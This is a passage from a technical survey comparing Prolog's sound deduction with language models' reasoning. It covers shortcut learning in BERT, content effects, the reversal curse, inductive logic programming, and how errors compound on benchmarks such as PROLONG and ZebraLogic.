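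Another test removed one sentence at a time from problems with provable statements. If the proof needed the removed sentence, the correct answer became "false". The model switched to "false" in 81% of these cases and kept answering "true" in the rest. Prolog cannot prove a query once a fact that every proof needs is removed.

### A network that could solve every problem

High scores at new depths suggested that a transformer can learn to follow rules. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on simpler problems, with propositional rules such as "If smart and cautious, sad" and facts about one person, Alice. Each problem used 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, rules with one to three conditions, and proofs of depth 0 to 6. The network was BERT, a 12-layer transformer that answers in one pass.

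Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT has the capacity for the task. They set its parameters by hand, with no training, so that a version with *n* layers solves every problem in the class that needs at most *n* − 2 steps. The first layer prepares the input, the last one reads off the answer, and each layer between them carries out one round of forward chaining:

1. Each adjective has a *signature*, a vector of length 1. The dot product of two different signatures is always below 0.5.
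2. The first layer stores each rule as three conditions and a conclusion. Each of these four parts holds a signature and a truth value, 0 or 1. Dummy conditions that are always true fill any gaps, so a fact becomes a rule with only dummy conditions.
3. In each reasoning layer, three attention heads, one for each condition, look for conclusions with the same signature. The score of a conclusion is β × (dot product of the signatures + truth value/4), where β is a large constant. A matching true conclusion scores 1.25β, a matching false one scores β, and any other scores less than 0.75β. Almost all the weight therefore goes to a matching conclusion, and a true one beats a false one. The head copies back at least 0.8 if a matching conclusion is true and at most 0.2 otherwise.
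4. The small network in the layer adds the three copied values and marks the rule's conclusion true if the sum reaches 2.4. Three true conditions give at least 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. If one is false, the sum is at most 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2.

The first layer also adds a dummy rule with a false condition for each adjective that appears as a condition, so that every lookup finds a match. A lookup for an unproved adjective then finds a false conclusion. The 12-layer version solved every problem up to depth 10.

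### The same problems from a different generator

Zhang and colleagues then trained ordinary copies of BERT on random problems from two generators. The *rule-priority* generator draws facts and rules at random and works out which adjectives follow. The *label-priority* generator first decides at random which adjectives are true and then draws rules that agree with those choices. Either generator can produce any problem in the class. The researchers generated 560,000 problems with each, for training and testing together. Accuracy in percent was as follows:

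| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
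| Both | Label-priority, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

The correct procedure is the same whichever generator produced the problem, so if a network had learned it, its accuracy would not fall from 95.5% to 57.3%. Training on both kinds of problem did not solve this. A small change to the label-priority generator brought accuracy at depth 6 back down to 55.2%.

One of the shortcuts the networks relied on was the number of rules. The statement was provable in 49.9% of rule-priority problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. To test whether BERT used this, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced set in which about half the statements were provable at every number of rules up to 80. The network trained on ordinary rule-priority problems scored 88.3% on the balanced set at depth 6, down from 95.5%. A network trained on balanced problems did better on label-priority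 problems at that depth, scoring 68.1% instead of 57.3%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that such shortcuts come from logic itself, not from careless data collection. Adding a rule or a fact never makes a provable statement unprovable, so the statement in question is more likely to be provable when a problem has more rules or facts. Rules with more conditions are harder to use, so the average rule length is another clue. Any collection of logic problems will contain correlations like these unless someone constructs it to avoid them, and nobody can list them all.

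Removing the shortcuts by discarding problems requires generating many more problems, especially when several features are balanced at once. If a fraction *p* of the problems with some feature have provable statements, balancing them without shrinking the dataset requires generating at least 1/(2 × min(*p*, 1 − *p*)) times as many. Among rule-priority problems with 15 facts, *p* is 0.908, so the factor is about 5.5. Among those whose average rule length also falls in a narrow range, *p* is 0.975 and the factor is 20. Among those that also have 58 rules, the factor is 55.6.

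### Whether training can get past the shortcuts

This argument shows that shortcuts exist in randomly generated problems, but not that a network must depend on them. The estimate assumes that researchers generate problems at random and discard some. Pairing each problem with a near-copy that has the opposite answer, as Vompa and Tammet did, balances many features at once. Wu's small transformer also learned a general mechanism after learning a shortcut.

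Zhang's networks also had to answer in a single pass. A model that writes out its steps may be able to solve longer problems than those in its training data. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that ordinary training can give a one-layer transformer this ability. The transformer follows a chain of assignments such as `a = -1`, `b = -a`, `c = -b`, in which each step applies an operation to the previous value.

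The length of chain the model can solve depends on the operations. If the values are the six positions of a dial and the operations are rotations, exactly one rotation leads from any position to any other, and a model trained on short chains can solve much longer ones. If the operations instead rearrange five items, many operations lead from one position to another. For example, 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements move the first item to second place. A model trained on these operations only solves chains up to a fixed multiple of the training length.

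The difference comes from where the model attends. At each step, it needs the last value it wrote and the next assignment. Training on rotations concentrates nearly all the attention on these two places. Training on rearrangements leaves some attention on other assignments, and a longer chain has more of them to interfere.

Huang and colleagues also proved that the model can overcome this limit by training on its own solutions. Each round of training doubles the length of the chains it can solve, up to the longest that their setting allows.

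These proofs go further than the earlier theorems about what transformers can compute, because they show that training finds the parameters. But the task is much simpler than deduction from rules. Only one assignment applies at each step, and no step has to establish several conditions. The proofs therefore do not show that a network trained on Zhang's problems would learn forward chaining.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a model that opens a separate context for each subproblem and passes only the answer back to the main computation. This keeps the details of other subproblems out of the model's input, so they cannot draw attention away from the current one.

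### When the conclusion sounds true

New words can also change how believable a conclusion is. If every student reads and some readers write essays, it does not follow that some students write essays, since the essay writers may all be non-students. Replacing "write essays" with "are professors" gives an argument of the same form, with the unlikely conclusion that some students are professors. People often accept the first argument and reject the second, although both are invalid. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) uses a pair like this to illustrate a *content effect*, in which beliefs about the subject matter influence a judgement about logic.

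In Prolog, the first argument becomes:

```
reads(X) :- student(X).
student(tim).
reads(someone).
writes_essays(someone).
```

Here `someone` is a made-up name for a reader who writes essays, and Tim is an example student. Given the query `?- student(W), writes_essays(W).`, Prolog tries Tim, finds no proof that he writes essays, and returns "false". It goes through the same steps if `professor` replaces `writes_essays` throughout.

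Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems and gave them to people and to language models including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. On simple comparisons, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, content had no measurable effect on accuracy. On arguments like those about students, both the people and the models were more accurate when the logically correct answer was also the believable one. Their most common mistake was accepting an invalid argument with a believable conclusion.

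The third task was the psychologist Peter Wason's card puzzle. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. They do much better if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Several of the models also did better with realistic rules, and large models generally did better than people. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites later work that found content effects in other rules of propositional logic.

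Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the source of the effect inside GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. Given "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", the model first favours B, because it repeats the opening sentence. An attention head in layer 11 then lowers the score of B, the term that appears in both premises, and later heads move C to the final position. This mechanism works for any letters. It is also necessary when real words replace the letters, but then heads that carry general knowledge also affect the result.

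Newer models show much less of this bias. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 arguments, half of them with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons". Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100.0% on problems where logic and belief agree and 99.2% on problems where they conflict. Four models had gaps of less than two points between these scores, while the small Llama 3.2 3B had the largest gap, 46.9 points. Swapping real words for invented ones changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer in fewer than 1% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B's in about a quarter.

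The large gaps are hard to interpret, though. Poddar and colleagues classified conclusions with invented words as unbelievable, so most of the problems fell into that category. Their counts imply that a program that always answered "invalid" would score 78% where logic and belief agree and 26% where they conflict, a gap of 52 points without using any beliefs. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, so much of its gap probably comes from rejecting nearly everything. The SemEval-2026 contest on this problem avoids the difficulty because, according to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), its 960 arguments are spread evenly over the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable.

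In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers mostly on one fixed ordering of items, then gave them a prompt that reversed it. When the networks had to answer immediately, they usually followed the ordering from training, except for neighbouring items. When they could write intermediate steps, they came to follow the prompt, and they needed more steps for items further apart.

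Large language models showed a similar split between material learned in training and new material. Russin and colleagues had them compare familiar items, such as countries by population, and people whose heights were given only in the prompt. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy on the familiar material rose as the two items got further apart in the ordering, while accuracy on the new material fell. Countries with very different populations are easy to tell apart from memory, but linking two distant people in a new ordering takes more steps.

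### The same fact in the other direction

A Prolog query can leave either argument open, so the fact `mother(mary_lee_pfeiffer,tom_cruise).` can be used to find both Tom Cruise's mother and Mary Lee Pfeiffer's child. Many Prolog systems index facts by their first argument, so finding the mother may take longer. A relation with another name needs its own rule, such as `child(X,Y) :- parent(Y,X).` Arithmetic with `is` does not work in both directions. With `double(X,Y) :- Y is 2*X.`, the query `?- double(3,Y).` gives 6, but `?- double(X,6).` produces an error, because `is` needs a value for X.

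A language model can be much better at recalling a fact from its training in one direction than in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it correctly named a parent 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name her son when given her name.

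GPT-4 may have seen some of these facts more often in one order, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They invented people and descriptions, such as a composer and the title of a work, and trained GPT-3 further on sentences that gave each pair in one order only. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. When the training sentences put the description first, the largest model answered 96.7% of questions in the same order and 0.1% in the reverse order. When they put the name first, it scored 50.0% and 0.0%. In that reverse test, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Larger models, more data and examples of other facts in both orders did not help.

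Berglund and colleagues suggest that this failure comes from how models are trained. Training on a sentence that puts the name before the description adjusts the parameters to make the description more likely after the name, but nothing in that step makes the name more likely after the description.

The reversal curse affects facts in the model's parameters, not facts in its prompt. When the researchers put a statement in the prompt and asked for its reverse, GPT-3 models of all sizes scored between 96.7% and 100%. Prolog looks up its facts in the program, so the fairer comparison is with a model that has the facts in its prompt.

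Some statements can't be validly reversed. Every robin is a bird, but not every bird is a robin. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the task through a relation and its inverse, such as "parent of" and "child of". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tests whether models misunderstand inverse relations. It attributes reversal failures mainly to word order in training, because training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in both directions.

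Other training methods reduce the reversal curse, but they may not teach a model to store a fact once and use it in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and make the model fill them in. These methods helped only if the model had to predict the first item in a fact as well as the second. The models' internal states suggested that they stored the two directions separately. Diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, are also less prone to the curse, though *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites analyses that still find reversal failures.

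The gap is much smaller in more recent models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, asking about each fact in both directions. It compared only facts that a model could complete correctly in the original passage. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Thinking first narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. All but one of the models did worse on reverse questions, but none did noticeably worse on them in multiple-choice form, where the models could often recognise an answer that they could not produce.

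These results show that a model can often answer a reverse question correctly if it writes more first. They do not show that training now stores facts symmetrically, because large training collections often contain a well-known fact in both orders. Calderon and colleagues could not control this, whereas Berglund's experiment did.

### Learning rules from examples

Prolog can answer only from the rules it is given, and it learns nothing from running a program. It also needs exact notation, so it could not read the reworded problems that Clark and colleagues collected from people, which used phrases such as Alan being "on the young side". The model trained on the longest chains of reasoning scored 66.6% on these problems without training on any rewordings, and a model trained on other rewordings scored 98.8%.

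*Inductive logic programming* lets a computer find the rules itself. Stephen Muggleton, a British computer scientist, named the field in 1991. The learner receives background facts, examples that should be true, and examples that should be false. It looks for rules that, together with the background facts, imply all the true examples and none of the false ones.

Take the three parent facts of the family program as background. The true examples are `grandparent(ann,cal)` and `grandparent(bob,dee)`, and the false ones are `grandparent(ann,bob)` and `grandparent(ann,dee)`. A simple learner starts with the most general rule and adds conditions:

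| Candidate rule | True examples derived | False examples derived | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `grandparent(X,Y).` | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Too general, so add a condition |
| `grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Y).` | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Discard |
| `grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z).` | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Too general, so add a condition |
| `grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y).` | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Accept |

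Adding a condition to a rule can only reduce what it derives. The second candidate derives no true example, so the learner can discard it and every longer version of it.

The accepted rule has variables, so it works for any family. After someone adds `parent(dee,eve).`, Prolog derives that Cal is Eve's grandparent, although Eve was not in any example. Four examples were enough because the learner searches only among rules that Prolog can run, which already apply to all names. Zhang's networks were trained on hundreds of thousands of problems and still failed on problems from another generator.

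However, the learned rule is a guess that does not follow logically from the examples. If all the grandparents in the examples were women and the background included a `female` relation, a rule with the extra condition `female(X)` would fit equally well. Learners commonly choose the shortest rule that fits.

One wrong example can be enough to mislead the learner. Suppose someone lists `grandparent(ann,dee)` as true, although Ann is Dee's great-grandparent. The accepted rule no longer derives all the true examples, but this one does:

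```
grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(V,W), parent(W,Y).
```

Under this rule, if Y has a grandparent, then everyone is a grandparent of Y. The rule fits all four examples, but it makes Cal his own grandparent. Many learners therefore tolerate a few errors in the examples if that allows a simpler rule.

The number of candidate rules also grows quickly. With ten two-place relations and three variables, there are 90 possible conditions and 117,480 ways to choose three. A person usually has to decide which relations the learner may use and how long its rules may be. If the background facts leave out a relation that the rule needs, the learner has to invent it, which makes the search much harder.

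## Reliability over long derivations

Because SLD resolution is sound, a long Prolog proof is no more likely to contain a mistake than a short one. This holds as long as the clauses are true, the Prolog system is correct, and there is enough time and memory to finish the proof.

The only evidence of a full-size language model's reliability is its success rate on a sample of problems, which can miss errors. A model that answers 300 questions without a mistake may still have an error rate of 1%, since a model with that rate gets 300 in a row right about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the same reasoning, showing that the error rate is below one in a million would take about three million questions without a mistake.

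### How small errors compound

Suppose a derivation has *n* steps, each correct with probability *p*, and one wrong step spoils the result. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the whole derivation is correct with probability *pⁿ*.

| Steps | *p* = 0.99 | *p* = 0.999 | *p* = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

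A derivation ten times as long needs about one-tenth the error rate per step to be equally reliable. Accuracy that is excellent on a test of separate questions is therefore far too low for a long chain of dependent steps. In Prolog, the probability *p* that a step is correct is 1 when the conditions of the guarantee hold, so reliability does not fall as the derivation gets longer.

Repeating each step can bring the error rate down. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Their system asked a language model for one move at a time, in a fresh prompt that gave only the current position. It repeated each request until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every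 other. If the correct move has probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the correct move wins the vote with probability

*pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*).

If repeated answers are independent, then with *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4 the vote picks the wrong move about once in 96 million moves, and the system has a 99% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error. Their system did complete the puzzle, which takes more than a million steps, without an error and using fairly small models, but the researchers had divided the task into steps themselves.

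### Errors that repeat

Repeated answers are often not independent. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried a similar voting method on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two equal blocks of pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping. They gave the model the winning strategy, so it only had to carry it out. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of attempts with 11 pieces on each side, which takes 143 moves, and in 16% with 12 pieces on each side, which takes 168.

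The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few "hard" moves it was wrong more than half the time. When the probability *p* of choosing the correct move is below 0.5, voting makes errors more likely. If *p* is 0.4, the correct move is the first to lead by three votes 23% of the time, and the first to lead by ten votes less than 2% of the time. The hard moves also differed between models, so the difficulty depends more on the model than on the puzzle.

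Pushkin and Abbé raised success with 13 pieces to 76% by having o4-mini predict eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, and then vote over these overlapping predictions. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, and the model can then revise it. This is a second way real derivations depart from *pⁿ*, which assumes that no step can repair an earlier one. In a related result, *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports that errors inserted late in written chains of reasoning did more harm to the final answer than identical early ones.

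Some steps also matter more than others. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the error rate on the rest falls towards zero as context builds up. If a 1,000-token answer contains 10 critical tokens with a 1% error rate and the others are safe, it is right about 90% of the time. If every token had a 1% error rate, it would be right about 0.004% of the time. They assembled this model from other studies and did not fit it to measurements. The model also assumes that the number of critical decisions grows slowly with length, which is plausible for an essay but not for a proof in which every step is necessary.

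The clearest measurement of how errors cluster in current models comes from Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their test has 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 groups of four close variants. They put each question to 18 models six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The last column of this table shows what *pⁿ* predicts for 16 independent answers.

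| Model | One answer correct | All 16 correct | *p*¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% when they had to be right all 16 times. This drop is much smaller than the formula predicts, because a model that gets a question wrong once tends to get it wrong again. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all four tries at a question in 97.5% of cases, almost as often as on a single try. Failures on different variants of a question were nearly independent. Gemini 4 Carbon got all four variants right 80.5% of the time, compared with the 77.4% expected if its failures had been unrelated.

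These figures are weak evidence about logic in particular. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and only two of the 136 groups test logical deduction. People had their worst results on the logical deduction questions, which the models almost always solved.

### Proofs up to 22 levels deep

Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested longer deductions with PROLONG, a benchmark of 2,400 questions about 1,200 Prolog programs, with proof depths from 0 to 22 in steps of two. To build a program, a generator starts from a query such as `p(o1,o2)`, writes a rule that concludes it, then writes a rule for each of the conditions, and continues down to facts. Each relation has only one rule, so a proof never involves a choice between clauses. The programs have no recursion or negation. For each program's unprovable question,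 the generator copies the facts for a second pair of objects and changes one argument in one of the copies, so that exactly one necessary fact is missing. Finally, it shuffles the clauses.

A complete proof uses each relation in the program once, so it has to establish as many goals as there are relations. The table gives medians for programs of different depths, along with the time SWI-Prolog took to prove the provable query.

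| Depth | Rules | Facts | Goals in the proof | Input tokens | SWI-Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 133 | 0.03 s |
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 21 | 351 | 0.03 s |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 229 | 2,543 | 0.05 s |
| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 1,557 | 17,059 | 0.13 s |
| 22 | 2,425 | 6,381 | 5,604 | 62,071 | 0.42 s |

Depth greatly understates the number of goals in a proof. A proof of depth 22 has more than 5,000, because nearly every rule has several conditions. If a model handled each goal correctly 99.99% of the time, its chance of completing the proof would be *pⁿ*, or 57%.

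All eight reasoning models were close to perfect on the shallowest programs, so they could read Prolog notation. Most approached chance (50%) beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy up to depth 16, but fell to 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 to depth 12, dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16, and was near chance at depth 22.

### The drift towards "unprovable"

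Half the queries at each depth are provable, yet Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 answered "unprovable" more and more often beyond depth 10. By depths 16 to 18 they gave almost no other answer. GPT-5.5 showed a milder form of the same bias. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models defaulted to "unprovable" when the proof became too long to follow.

Simple oversights could produce much the same pattern. Overlooking one necessary fact or rule makes a provable query look unprovable, but the same mistake on an unprovable query still leads to the right answer. A model that overlooked one goal in 1,000 at random and otherwise reasoned perfectly would answer about 80% of provable queries correctly at depth 10, 21% at depth 16 and 0.4% at depth 22, while getting every unprovable query right. Its overall accuracy would fall from 90% to 61% and then to 50%. The real models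 got some unprovable queries wrong, so oversights can't be the whole explanation.

The models' written reasoning at depth 22 supports this account in part. In the provable cases that GPT-5.5 got wrong, its reasoning summary typically began correctly but then described a necessary fact or rule as missing, although it was in the program. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did this for 97 of the 100 provable queries, each time naming a supposedly unsupported condition.

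The models often answered "unprovable" correctly without identifying the missing fact. GPT-5.5 gave 84 correct "unprovable" answers, but only 34 of its summaries identified the missing fact. Another 21 wrongly identified provable facts as missing, 15 gave a vague or incomplete proof, and 14 gave only the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's final answers were correct on 91% of these queries, but it named the missing fact in only 11% of its 91 correct answers.

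The audit may undercount how often GPT-5.5 identified the missing fact, because OpenAI releases only a summary of the model's reasoning. The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to classify the failures and checked only a tenth of the classifications by hand.

### Depth or length?

In the main test, a deeper proof always came with a longer program. The correlation between depth and program length was 0.97, so those results can't show which of the two caused the decline. Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked questions of different depths about each one. They ran this test on four open models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three versions of Qwen. Here is the average accuracy of the four:

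| Depth of the question | Program just long enough | Program of about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

A question of depth 0 only requires checking whether a particular fact is in the program. Even so, accuracy dropped by almost 14 points when the fact was among hundreds of other clauses. In programs of the same length, accuracy fell by another 17 points between depth 0 and depth 10. In a regression, program length and depth had effects of similar size. Prolog has neither problem. Unification compares a goal with a clause in the same way however many other clauses the program contains, so extra clauses only make Prolog slower.

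### How far the PROLONG result reaches

The output cap, 64,000 tokens per question for most models, may have lowered some scores. The two Qwen3.5 models sometimes ran out of tokens even at depth 10. The cap probably affected GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini less, because they averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth. But a typical proof at depth 22 has 5,604 goals, so these models averaged fewer than four tokens per goal and can't have written out the full derivation. Even the full 64,000 tokens would allow only 11 per goal. At depth 10, the cap allowed about 280 tokens per goal, and the four open models still averaged only 70%.

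All eight models date from February to April 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have since superseded the two strongest, and current models may well stay accurate at greater depths. The test also didn't allow tools. A model that can run Prolog doesn't have to carry out the derivation itself, and *PrologMCP* reports near-perfect accuracy with this approach, though on much shallower problems.

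### Three generations of models on short proofs

PrOntoQA is a benchmark program that generates true-or-false questions needing one to three steps of deduction, and results on it have become outdated within a year or two. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) tracked the progress of leading models on its hardest setting, in which the premises contradict real-world facts and irrelevant statements are mixed in with the useful ones. They gave each model up to 300 questions under each of several sets of instructions.

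| Model | Year tested | No special instructions | Told to reason forwards from the facts | Tokens written without instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 47% | 69% | 20 |
| Gemini Pro | 2023 | 48% | 72% | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 83% | 95% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 73% | 98% | 88 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 83% | 97% | 316 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 93% | 95% | 300 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 94% | 97% | 1,812 |
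| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 99% | 100% | 214 |
| o3 | 2025 | 97% | 100% | 891 |

Without special instructions, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro scored within the range consistent with flipping a coin, which is about 41% to 59% on 300 questions.

McGinness and Baumgartner attribute the gains between 2023 and 2024 to the newer models writing out a chain of thought without being asked. GPT-4 usually answered with a single word, while GPT-4o wrote about 300 tokens. When the researchers told GPT-4 to reason step by step in a particular order, none of the 2024 models did significantly better than it. *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025), which covered only the 2023 and 2024 models, concluded that progress had stalled. The 2025 models soon did better, and McGinness and Baumgartner credit the improvement to training that teaches models to reason at length before answering.

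The instructions also included a top-down strategy, which works backwards from the question as Prolog does. GPT-4 answered 98.7% of questions correctly under these instructions, but followed the requested order in only 46% of its correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 followed it in 97%.

The near-perfect scores here are for derivations of only three steps. When told to reason forwards, o3 correctly answered all 123 questions it completed, but a model with a 2% error rate would do that about 8% of the time. McGinness and Baumgartner also had three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters translate the questions for Z3, an exact solver that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. The combinations scored between 98.3% and 100% and used about a fifth as much computation as DeepSeek-R1.

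### Puzzles that need search

PROLONG's proofs are long, but no step involves a choice. Other problems are hard because they require trying many possibilities and abandoning most of them. For *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 puzzles in which the solver has to work out from clues who lives in each of a row of houses, what they drink, and so on. A typical clue is that the person who loves cooking lives directly left of the milk drinker. With *N* houses and *M* attributes there are (*N*!)*ᴹ* possible grids, so three houses with three attributes give 216 and six with six give about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. An answer counts only if every cell is correct.

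| Model | Under 10³ grids | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |

The reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1, did far better than the others, though all four models are now old. Making a model larger helped only on small puzzles. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in the largest class.

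Lin and colleagues also measured difficulty by the number of contradictions that force Z3 to backtrack before it finds the solution. On puzzles with fewer than 20 contradictions, o1-preview, an early version of o1, wrote about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per contradiction. Above 30 contradictions, the total number of tokens levelled off, much as it did for the models in PROLONG that wrote under 20,000 tokens at every depth.

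GPT-4o solved 31.7% of the puzzles on a single attempt. In 128 attempts per puzzle, it found the solution at least once for 69.1% of them, but that helps fully only if the correct attempt can be identified. Choosing by majority vote raised the score only to 37.6%, because the correct grid was a minority answer on most of the harder puzzles. Asking the model to look for mistakes in its own answer raised the single-attempt score to 33.0%.

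Search can take Prolog a long time too. A simple program could generate complete grids and test each one against the clues, but at a million grids per second this could take more than 4,000 years for the largest puzzles. A better program tests each clue as soon as it has filled in the cells the clue mentions, which rules out huge numbers of grids at once. Lin and colleagues cite a 2009 proof that puzzles of this kind are NP-complete, which means that a solution is easy to check but no known method finds one efficiently for every large puzzle. An exact solver may therefore run out of time on a large enough puzzle, but it does not return a grid that breaks a clue.

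### How Prolog programs go wrong

The soundness theorem takes the clauses as given, but people make mistakes when writing them. Each row of this table changes one thing in the family program.

| Mistake | What happens |
|---|---|
| `ancestor(X,Y) :- parnet(X,Y).` (misspelled condition) | SWI-Prolog stops with an error, because nothing defines `parnet`. |
| `parnet(cal,dee).` (misspelled fact) | `?- ancestor(ann,dee).` returns "false". |
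| `parent(bob,Cal).` (capital letter) | `Cal` is now a variable, so Bob is everyone's parent, and `?- ancestor(ann,ann).` returns "true". SWI-Prolog prints a warning when it loads the program. |
| No full stop after `parent(bob,cal)` | SWI-Prolog reports a syntax error, skips this fact and the next one, and loads the rest. `?- ancestor(ann,dee).` then returns "false". |

The misspelled fact is the most dangerous of these, because the system prints no error or warning and answers "false", the same answer it correctly gives for a query that doesn't follow. After a syntax error the system prints a message, but a program that calls Prolog automatically may ignore it. *PrologMCP* collects such messages and returns them to the language model that wrote the code.

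Other failures occur while the program runs. A query that loops forever gives no answer, and one whose proof outgrows the available memory ends with an error. A limit on search depth can prevent endless loops, but the system may then stop before it reaches a proof. *PrologMCP* sets such a limit and reports when a query has reached it, so the caller can retry with a higher limit instead of treating the result as final.

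The compounding formula also applies to Prolog, with the number of clauses in place of the number of steps. If each of 1,000 clauses has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are correct is 37%. But the same two ancestor rules work for a family line of any length, and a false clause doesn't affect a proof that doesn't use it.

### Errors, silence and confident wrong answers

When Prolog can't complete a derivation, it usually returns an error message or no answer, while a language model usually still produces an answer. Of the 5,823 failures in Kelly and colleagues' test, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals, and 2% reached the output limit before giving an answer.

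*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of a wrong answer that looks complete. Qwen3-4B, a small model, had to solve the Towers of Hanoi with seven disks, which takes at least 127 moves. Its first 22 moves were correct. Move 23 put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3, and the model went on writing illegal moves in the same format. At move 63 it wrote that all the disks were on the final peg. A Prolog program with the rules of the puzzle would have rejected move 23, because no clause allows it.

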